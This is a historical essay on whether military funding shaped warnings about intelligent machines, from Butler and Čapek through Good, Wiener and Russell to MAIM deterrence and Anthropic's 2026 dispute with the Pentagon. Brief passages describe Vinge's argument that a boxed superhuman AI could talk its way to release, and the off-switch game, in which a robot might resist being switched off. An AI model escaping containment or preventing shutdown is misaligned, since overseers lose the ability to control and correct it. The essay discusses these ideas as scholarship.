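The comparison must include researchers who took military money without being alarmed. The obvious candidates are the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, John McCarthy, and Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. It must also include people who gave warnings without military money, such as Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek, and people who were neither funded by the military nor alarmed, of whom the economist Alfred Marshall is an early example.

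| | Presented intelligent machines as a danger | Gave no comparable warning |
|---|---|---|
| Military money | Good; later, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT | Licklider; McCarthy; Armer; Simon and Newell, with a reservation |
| No military money | Butler; Čapek | Marshall; the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting on AI |

A prediction that machines will surpass people belongs in the "danger" column only if the writer presents it as a danger or a loss, as Turing did when he said we should feel humbled. Licklider and Simon predicted it cheerfully, so their predictions don't qualify. Turing and Wiener are not in the table because neither fits a row. A civilian grant had brought Turing to Manchester, but he may also have been consulting for GCHQ, and Wiener refused weapons work but taught at a university with many military contracts.

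If military money made people see machines as dangerous, most funded people should have given warnings and most unfunded people should not have. The strong version of the relocation argument also predicts that warnings by funded people will contain claims that are missing from warnings by unfunded people.

### Licklider and the Air Force's 1980 estimate

Licklider worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a military contractor near Boston. A footnote in his *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) credits the Air Force's research office with supporting most of the background work. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking up information or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over this work while people set the goals and judged the results. He compared the partnership to that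 of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he readily conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". A group studying the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history.

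Good's 1958 forecast gave similar dates, and he too had defence money. But only Good warned that the machines might exterminate us.

Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" comes closest to a warning in two places. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not say who would set them afterwards. He also wanted people to handle very improbable situations, because their combined probability is often too large to neglect. This is a sensible safeguard against situations a program's designers had not foreseen, but he presented it as part of the division of labour between people and computers, without expressing alarm.

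Licklider also knew Wiener's ideas. He observed that we tell computers each step to take but tell people what to achieve, and he looked forward to computers that could work out their own way to a stated goal. He explained goals with a joke adapted from Wiener, about travellers to Los Angeles who keep reducing the amount by which they are not yet in the smog. Two months later, Wiener warned in *Science* that we might give such machines the wrong goal.

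The military's influence on Licklider's paper is easy to find. He imagined a general whose battle would be over before the computer had dealt with the second step of the plan. He thought commanders might have only ten minutes for a critical decision, and might need computers that could talk because generals could not be taken away from work to learn typing. Wiener saw the speed of machines as a danger, but Licklider saw it as a reason to connect people and computers more closely. The Air Force's problems probably shaped what he wrote, but they led him to ask for better computers rather than warn about them.

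### McCarthy's laboratory and its critics

McCarthy had civilian funding before he had military funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, according to his late-1980s review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal suggested that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but did not describe this as dangerous. Funding proposals seldom dwell on the dangers of the work, whether the funder is civilian or military.

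McCarthy recalled that he and his colleague Marvin Minsky started their AI group at MIT in 1958 under the armed services' joint contract with the Research Laboratory of Electronics. The same contract had supported Wiener's circle, and it now supported two of the people trying hardest to build intelligent machines. McCarthy wrote in the review that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

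McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962 and set up a laboratory there with money from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022) quotes a 1989 interview in which McCarthy said that after ARPA provided the money, it "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". He remembered the agency becoming more demanding around 1970, when it wanted results within two years and preferred "things that go bang" to robotics. In April 1972, during the Vietnam War, campus groups invited him to a discussion of war-related research at Stanford. He replied that he would attend and defend the propriety of his project.

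Searson argues that the money still mattered, because it determined which projects went ahead. The laboratory worked on machines that could see and handle objects, and McCarthy wrote that they might be faster, stronger or "more expendable" than people, which would have appealed to a military sponsor. But McCarthy had his own reasons for wanting such machines, and the agency's later loss of interest in robotics suggests that his plans did not always match its needs.

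McCarthy's notes from the early 1970s are very optimistic about technology. He thought street cameras would make cities safe, and he listed AI transforming humanity among the ways of enhancing people. He wrote that the best way to solve a moral problem was to make it a technical one. In a 1995 paper he advised against giving robots humanlike emotions, but mainly because people would start treating them as persons. This caution about design was much milder than Turing's or Good's warnings.

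At the time, critics of military-funded AI complained about this lack of fear. McCarthy's review quotes one of them, Athanasiou, who wrote that the Defense Department was behind AI "all the way" and that "the old myths of tragic hubris" did not trouble AI scientists. McCarthy dismissed this as bombast. According to the relocation argument, military money is to blame for the fear of machines, but Athanasiou associated that money with people who had too little fear.

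Weizenbaum was a military-funded researcher who did become alarmed. He wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, as part of an ARPA-funded MIT project, and was disturbed by how readily people felt a connection with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he also accused his colleagues of being beholden to military research money. Military funding influenced him, as it did Wiener, by provoking his opposition.

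McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) objected that McCarthy repeatedly attributed his views to "new left" ideology. Each man had attributed the other's position to politics or funding, which could not settle whether computers should make decisions that need wisdom.

### Simon and Newell's forecasts

Simon and Newell's work had military support from the start. RAND employed both when they began to collaborate, and Newell still had a post there when Simon gave their joint talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), at an operations researchers' banquet in November 1957. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important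 new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which happened thirty years late.

Psychologists and mathematicians criticised the talk heavily, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein report, but Simon did not become more cautious. In 1960 he wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organisation.

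The reservation in the table concerns the end of the 1957 talk, when Simon said that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed. He hoped that people would understand their own minds before that happened. His remark resembles Turing's about being humbled, though Simon was more hopeful. If it counts as a warning, Simon and Newell belong in the other column, but it is much milder than Good's fear of extermination or Wiener's fear of a machine with the wrong purpose.

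In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh suggests a reason for the optimism. Early AI had little to sell, so researchers had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was just around the corner. If so, patronage shaped what they said by encouraging bold promises. But Haigh is inclined to see the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Kelly's dissertation *Technology as Historical Imaginary* finds that Simon, McCarthy and Minsky were genuinely committed to sweeping claims about how much technology would change society. They may well have both believed their promises and found them useful for raising money.

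A defender of the relocation argument could answer that these men were afraid but kept quiet to protect their funding. That would also be military influence, but the money would have suppressed warnings. Good's warning would then be harder to explain, since he gave it while working for the British navy. The argument needs evidence that patronage encouraged the fear, and private letters in which Licklider or McCarthy admitted to hiding it would instead be evidence that patronage suppressed warnings.

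### Butler's machines and Darwin

Butler was an Englishman running a sheep farm in New Zealand when he published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, under the name Cellarius. He had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and wondered what would happen if its reasoning applied to machines. He developed the argument in three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), which present it as a treatise by a philosopher in an imaginary country. Put together, it goes like this:

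1. Living things vary slightly, pass on their differences, and leave more descendants if they suit their surroundings. Over many generations this can turn a simple creature into a clever one.
2. Machines change in a similar way. Makers copy earlier models with small differences, and buyers keep the useful ones in production.
3. Machines are changing much faster than animals or plants.
4. Their lack of consciousness today is no guarantee for the future, since a mollusc has very little consciousness either, and cleverer animals came later.
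5. Machines need people to reproduce, but some plants need bees. As long as building better machines pays, people will go on doing it.

Butler concluded that machines would eventually be to us what we are to the horse and the dog. He thought they would probably treat us kindly while they needed us to feed and repair them. But the 1863 letter ends by calling for war to the death against every machine, and in the novel the people of Erewhon have destroyed their machines.

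The comparison with Darwin is weak at step 2. Buyers choose machines that serve them, so selection should produce obedient machines, just as breeders have produced obedient dogs. Butler had an answer in *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe his machines as living like parasites on people's preference for material comfort. Each improvement benefits the person who buys it, while everyone becomes less able to manage without machines. Even an obedient machine could therefore make people dependent on it, but this doesn't explain why it would acquire aims of its own.

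It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant this. He liked paradoxes, and in an 1865 letter to the same newspaper he argued the opposite, that machines are extensions of the human body and improve us. Still, anyone who read the novel, including Turing, could find his warning there.

Like Butler, Marshall started from Darwin and had no military money. He had a similar idea at almost the same time but, unlike Butler, did not treat it as a threat. In about 1867 he told a Cambridge debating society about a machine whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so the machine would learn to associate things that happened together. Marshall added that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that natural selection would then favour the best. He wanted to find out how much of the mind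 a physical mechanism could explain.

### Čapek's robots

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". His robots are made of artificial living matter and look like people. A factory sells them as cheap workers, and robots do nearly all the work of making more robots. One of the scientists then experiments with giving them feelings such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. The humans trapped in the factory realise they can bargain only with the secret formula for the living matter, without which the robots will die out.

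In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, people stop working and then stop having children, and governments arm the robots and use them as soldiers. Čapek wrote it soon after the First World War, without military funding. War can therefore influence the content of a warning even when the military hasn't paid the writer.

Writers could also draw on the Cold War without military funding, because the arms race was in the newspapers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes two warnings from 1966. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself until it takes over the planet. A writer called Cade argued that any nation that paid for such a machine would want to use it fully, and so would let it make major decisions. Whoever paid Jones and Cade, both made more use of the arms race than Turing did in 1951 or Good in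 1965.

### What the earlier writers had, and what they lacked

Several of the claims in the famous warnings appear in Butler and Čapek, but two important ones do not.

| Claim | Butler | Čapek | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may take our place as the leading species | Yes | Yes | Turing in 1951 |
| People come to depend on machines and lose the ability to manage without them | Yes | Yes | Wiener's Greek slave and Roman master |
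| Rivalry or profit keeps everyone building | Profit | Profit and war | Good, late in life |
| A machine follows its instructions exactly and causes a disaster | No | No | Wiener in 1960 |
| Machines design better machines, faster and faster | In part | No | Good in 1965 |

The claims to examine for military influence are those missing from the writers who had no military money. The best candidate is Wiener's warning that machines would follow instructions literally. It may owe something to his anti-aircraft gun project, but the evidence for that link is only suggestive.

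Good's argument has a longer civilian history. Butler described machines that made other machines and improved from one generation to the next, but people still designed them. Taylor and Dorin find machines that design their own offspring in S. Fowler Wright's science fiction story "Automata" (1929). In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. It serves them so well that they lose their intelligence, and it leaves so that they can learn to look after themselves.

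Magazine writers had the central idea thirty years before Good. He turned it into an explicit argument that started from a definition, and none of the earlier works sets out all the steps of that argument.

### The limits of the comparison

These cases are few and hand-picked. Licklider, McCarthy, Simon and Newell are famous because they built things or promised to, and people who build a technology tend to be hopeful about it whoever pays them. Military-funded philosophers or novelists might have been more pessimistic.

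The comparison also includes too few computer researchers without military funding. Haigh estimates that military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research money in the 1950s, and finds that they paid, directly or indirectly, for most American computing projects of the 1940s and 1950s. Almost nobody in the field can therefore serve as an example of a researcher like Licklider without Air Force money. The Dartmouth proposal comes closest, but it is a single document by people who mostly had other connections with defence. Butler and Čapek differed from American engineers in many ways besides funding. They lived in other countries, wrote before electronic computers existed, and wanted to entertain their readers.

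Someone who gave no warning in one paper may have given one elsewhere. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) points out that the field has inspired both hope and dread since it began, so further searching could move some names in the table.

The historical record also favors famous warnings. Later readers look for people who foresaw the danger, so they reprint Butler and forget writers who thought about the same machines without worrying. Marshall's paper wasn't published until 1994, and Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English. It isn't known how many other papers that gave no warning are still in archives.

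There are too few cases to show whether military money made a warning somewhat more or less likely. They do show that a writer could warn about machines without it, as Butler did, and that a researcher could have the money, expect machines to surpass us and still look forward to it, as Licklider did.

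## What later writers on AI risk took from these texts

A warning from 1951 or 1965 could shape today's field only if later writers read it and used it. Several have quoted Good and Wiener, but they may have learned the ideas from the old texts, or reached them some other way and cited the texts afterwards as precedents. If military work influenced the early warnings, that influence could have reached the present through writers who learned from them, but hardly through writers who only cited them as precedents.

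### Good's argument in Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to revive Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, neither of them military. He quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

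Vinge may have encountered Good's ideas early. He clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s of a rule he credited to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, though he could not find where Good had published it. But Vinge published a story about amplified intelligence, "Bookworm, Run!", in March 1966, and it isn't clear whether he heard the rule before or after that. Of the thirty sources he listed, nine are works of fiction, and none is by Turing or Wiener.

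The word "singularity" has closer military ties. Vinge quoted a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled von Neumann talking about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam and von Neumann had both worked on nuclear weapons. But mathematicians use the word for any point where a function stops behaving normally, and Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

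Vinge also made an argument that Good had not. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines locked up and using only their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the prisoner of people who think a million times more slowly. While the guards met for an hour, the prisoner would have about 114 years to think of helpful advice that happened to lead to its release. Wiener had also worried about the speed of machines, but Vinge did not cite him.

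Vinge was as pessimistic about stopping the machines altogether as Good became in old age. He thought each advance in automation brought so great an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This is the closest he came to discussing the arms race, and military advantage is only one of the three kinds he named.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known people to argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, seems to have got the idea of superhuman AI from Vinge. His teenage essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) quotes Vinge on the moment when extrapolation breaks down. Yudkowsky then wanted to reach that moment as quickly as possible, and decided only some years later that it was dangerous. He credited Good in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), where he distinguished Good's claim from Vinge's and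 Kurzweil's. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) he took up the gap in Good's reasoning by asking whether using the gains from each redesign for further design work would produce larger or smaller gains the next time.

Yudkowsky borrowed one analogy from the atomic bomb project. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), he compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. With a factor slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away, but at 1.0006 it doubled in about 1,155 generations, or roughly two minutes. Yudkowsky wanted to show that slow research can produce a process that runs much faster than the research did. The reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he used only the physics,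 as Turing had when he wrote about critical size in 1950.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider public with *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reproduced on Bookmate, he introduces Good as the chief statistician of Turing's codebreaking team and says Good may have been the first to state the essentials of the idea, which may be right if fiction is excluded. Bostrom calls Good's paragraph "oft-quoted", so it was already a standard citation by 2014. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and the passage doesn't show whether Good's work prompted his interest.

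### Russell and Wiener's warning about purpose

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done the most to revive Wiener's 1960 warning that we should be sure a machine has the purpose we really want. The dates suggest that he came across the warning after he had identified the problem himself. In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it, but his interest then was in how animals and people act, not in catastrophe. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he says he began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI in 2013. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, opens with Wiener's sentence.

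"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) turned Wiener's warning about giving machines the wrong purpose into a mathematical game. A person and a robot both score points for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. The robot has to learn them by watching, asking and allowing correction. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), by the same four researchers, examined when such a robot would let somebody turn it off.

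In an invented example, a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan will gain its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it will lose the owner 10. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it waits, and the owner switches it off only when the plan is bad, the expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, waiting would gain nothing, and if the owner sometimes pressed the switch by mistake, the robot would have a reason to prevent that.

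This improves on Wiener, who warned about giving a machine the wrong purpose but didn't say how to build one that doubts its purpose. But it works only if the owner can judge the machine's plan in time. The machines Wiener described act too fast for that, so it doesn't solve his harder case.

Wiener's work on anti-aircraft guns had little influence on any of this. Russell took from Wiener a clear statement of a problem he was already working on, and illustrated it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell resembles Wiener more closely on weapons. He has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons and helped to make "Slaughterbots" (2017), a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt people.

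### The sentences later writers left out

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote Good almost always leave out his opening sentence, in which he claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Vinge left it out, and so did Bostrom in the passage where he introduces Good. Barrat adds that people who quote Good often also drop his condition that the machine be docile, though two prominent writers, Vinge and Bostrom, kept it.

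The passage in the 1965 paper that most invites a Cold War reading, its opening sentence, was therefore the one later writers repeated least. There is an innocent explanation for this, because the famous paragraph contains a complete argument, while the opening sentence makes a claim that Good did not explain there. It would also have been odd for Vinge to quote that sentence in an essay predicting the end of the human era. Bostrom was not hiding Good's military past either, since he mentioned the codebreaking in the sentence before the quotation.

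Good's later change of "survival" to "extinction" reached even fewer readers. He made it in a biographical note for a computing society's award in 1998. Barrat says that nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and that probably only Good's assistant knew it existed until she gave Barrat a copy. The note's remark about international competition therefore had almost no readers until Barrat's book came out in 2013, when Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had long been writing about AI risk.

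Similarly, the 2016 paper quotes Wiener but omits his machine trained on war games. An ellipsis also replaces his point that a machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, which is one of two features of his warning that resemble the gun problem. The other is the gap between a measure and what people want, which Russell made famous.

If the military element was in the sentences that Vinge, Bostrom and Russell left out, their readers could not have absorbed it from them. This would be true even if, as a defender of the relocation argument could say, later writers cleaned up the texts and so concealed where the ideas came from.

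### Nuclear strategy comes in by another door

Cold War thinking entered the field mostly because later writers sought it out in history books. Bostrom compared the leads that countries had held in earlier technology races, including the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, to judge whether one AI project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Russell used the history of nuclear physics to show how quickly an expert can be wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

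The comparisons became more military as governments took an interest. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take over building superintelligence in something like the Manhattan Project. He opened his chapter on the intelligence explosion with Good's definition and compared the move to superintelligence with the move from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence.

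"Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025) goes furthest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expected China to respond by sabotaging it. They thought such sabotage could be the basis of a stable peace, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

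The reasoning starts from Good's explosion. If AI systems take over AI research, a country with a small lead might soon have one that nobody could close. Its rivals would face either domination by that country or a catastrophe if it lost control of its machines. They would therefore try to stop the project, and each step would be more drastic than the last:

1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
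2. They secretly interfere with it, for example by spoiling the training of a model.
3. They attack its data centres or power supply openly over computer networks.
4. If all this fails, they bomb the data centres.

Any country considering rushing to build superintelligence would expect this response, and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make the threat clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them. Alongside deterrence, they proposed keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and building up America's chip industry.

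RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025). The main difficulty is that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a country to strike before anything has happened, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that everyone would notice. The target would be a building full of computers whose purpose may be unclear, and the owner may have copies of the work elsewhere.

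Suppose, for illustration, that one large training run in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognise 90 per cent of the real bids but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If every flagged run were attacked, about two attacks in three would hit a project that was no threat, and each attack could start a war. Inspections would reduce the false alarms, but countries that trust each other enough to allow inspections have less need to threaten attacks.

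This is the clearest case of military ideas shaping the content of a text about AI risk. It has a strategic doctrine, an escalation ladder and a national rival, little of which appears in Turing, Good or Wiener. Two of its authors also had defence connections. Schmidt had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, and Scale AI announced a Pentagon contract for AI in military planning the same month. The relocation argument would therefore be much stronger as a criticism of some writing from 2025 than of the warnings it is meant to explain.

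### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Leaders of all four had publicly warned about dangerous AI, so the companies' later conduct is a modern test of whether military funding changes what people say.

The companies had already loosened their rules on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Both changes came before the contracts, so the contracts cannot have caused them, though the hope of contracts might have. The changes also concerned what the companies would do rather than what they said about risk.

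Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has made the most detailed case against the arrangement. In "Mind the Gap" (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers were preoccupied with chatbots helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons, while armed forces were adopting the same kind of model for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Those systems make mistakes, can expose the personal data they were trained on, and give an enemy new ways to attack.

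Khlaaf and West went further in "Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security" (2025). Engineers who analysed nuclear systems during the Cold War set explicit limits on how often a dangerous failure could happen, and defence systems still have to meet such limits. Khlaaf and West accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing these limits with vaguer tests of their own, and of using talk of an arms race and human extinction to justify the change. On this view, today's discussion of AI safety has inherited too little from Cold War engineering.

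Companies have answered that democracies need the technology. When Google changed its principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. This argument explains why a company might sell to the Pentagon, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's point about error rates. Anthropic gave a more specific answer by accepting most military work and refusing two kinds.

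### Anthropic's refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

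Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the consequences a mistake might have. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. In January 2026 he published a long essay calling for firm limits on both. The same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI that included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into contracts.

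On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or use emergency powers to compel its help on the grounds that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

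Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. Gebru and Torres also connect AI safety to Effective Altruism and Silicon Valley, though their politics are very different from his. According to the relocation argument, the worry about AI expresses the military's outlook, but Hegseth, the head of the American military, called a form of that worry foreign to the military.

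The two courts that heard the dispute disagreed about what Hegseth had punished. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026, concluding that the government had retaliated against speech. She noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and gave it a high security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and the department complained in its memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

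On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a second designation, made under a different law. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's answer on free speech. The majority said that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had responded by giving it a contract. It also said that officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he rejected the contract term.

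Both courts asked what had changed just before the punishment. Lin concluded that it was the publicity, since the restrictions were not new. The majority in Washington concluded that it was the refusal, since the advocacy had begun earlier. The timing can't show which court was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. The memorandum's complaints about the press also support Lin's conclusion. A good point in the majority's favor is that the department had passed up two years of opportunities to silence warnings about AI.

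The appeals court also had to decide what kind of danger Anthropic presented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stopped working, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

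The Pentagon was worried that somebody else had chosen its machine's purposes. Wiener would have recognised the problem, though his own question was whether a machine's purpose was the one people really wanted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's (2026) *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since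 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Whether the money changed what companies say

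Anthropic warned about AI both before and during its military contract, and it gave up the contract rather than drop two of its restrictions. It is therefore a poor example of a company whose warnings were suppressed or inspired by military money. But the money did coincide with steadily more permissive terms, up to those last two restrictions. On this evidence, the military had more effect on what the company allowed than on what it said.

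The contract was also the smaller part of the pressure on Anthropic, worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, because so many of its other customers also work for the government. Licklider and McCarthy could have lost a grant, but a company today can also lose every customer that does business with its government funder.

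The Pentagon's choice of suppliers may matter more than any attempt to persuade them. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked, though he was describing a competitor. If the Pentagon buys only from companies that set no conditions, it doesn't need to change anyone's mind, just as it could fund von Neumann and do without Wiener.

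There is also some evidence of fear. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the California court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared the same treatment. These were predictions by people who had taken a side, not examples of withdrawn warnings. To find such examples, a researcher would have to compare what OpenAI, Google and xAI published about the dangers of AI before and after they took the Pentagon's money.
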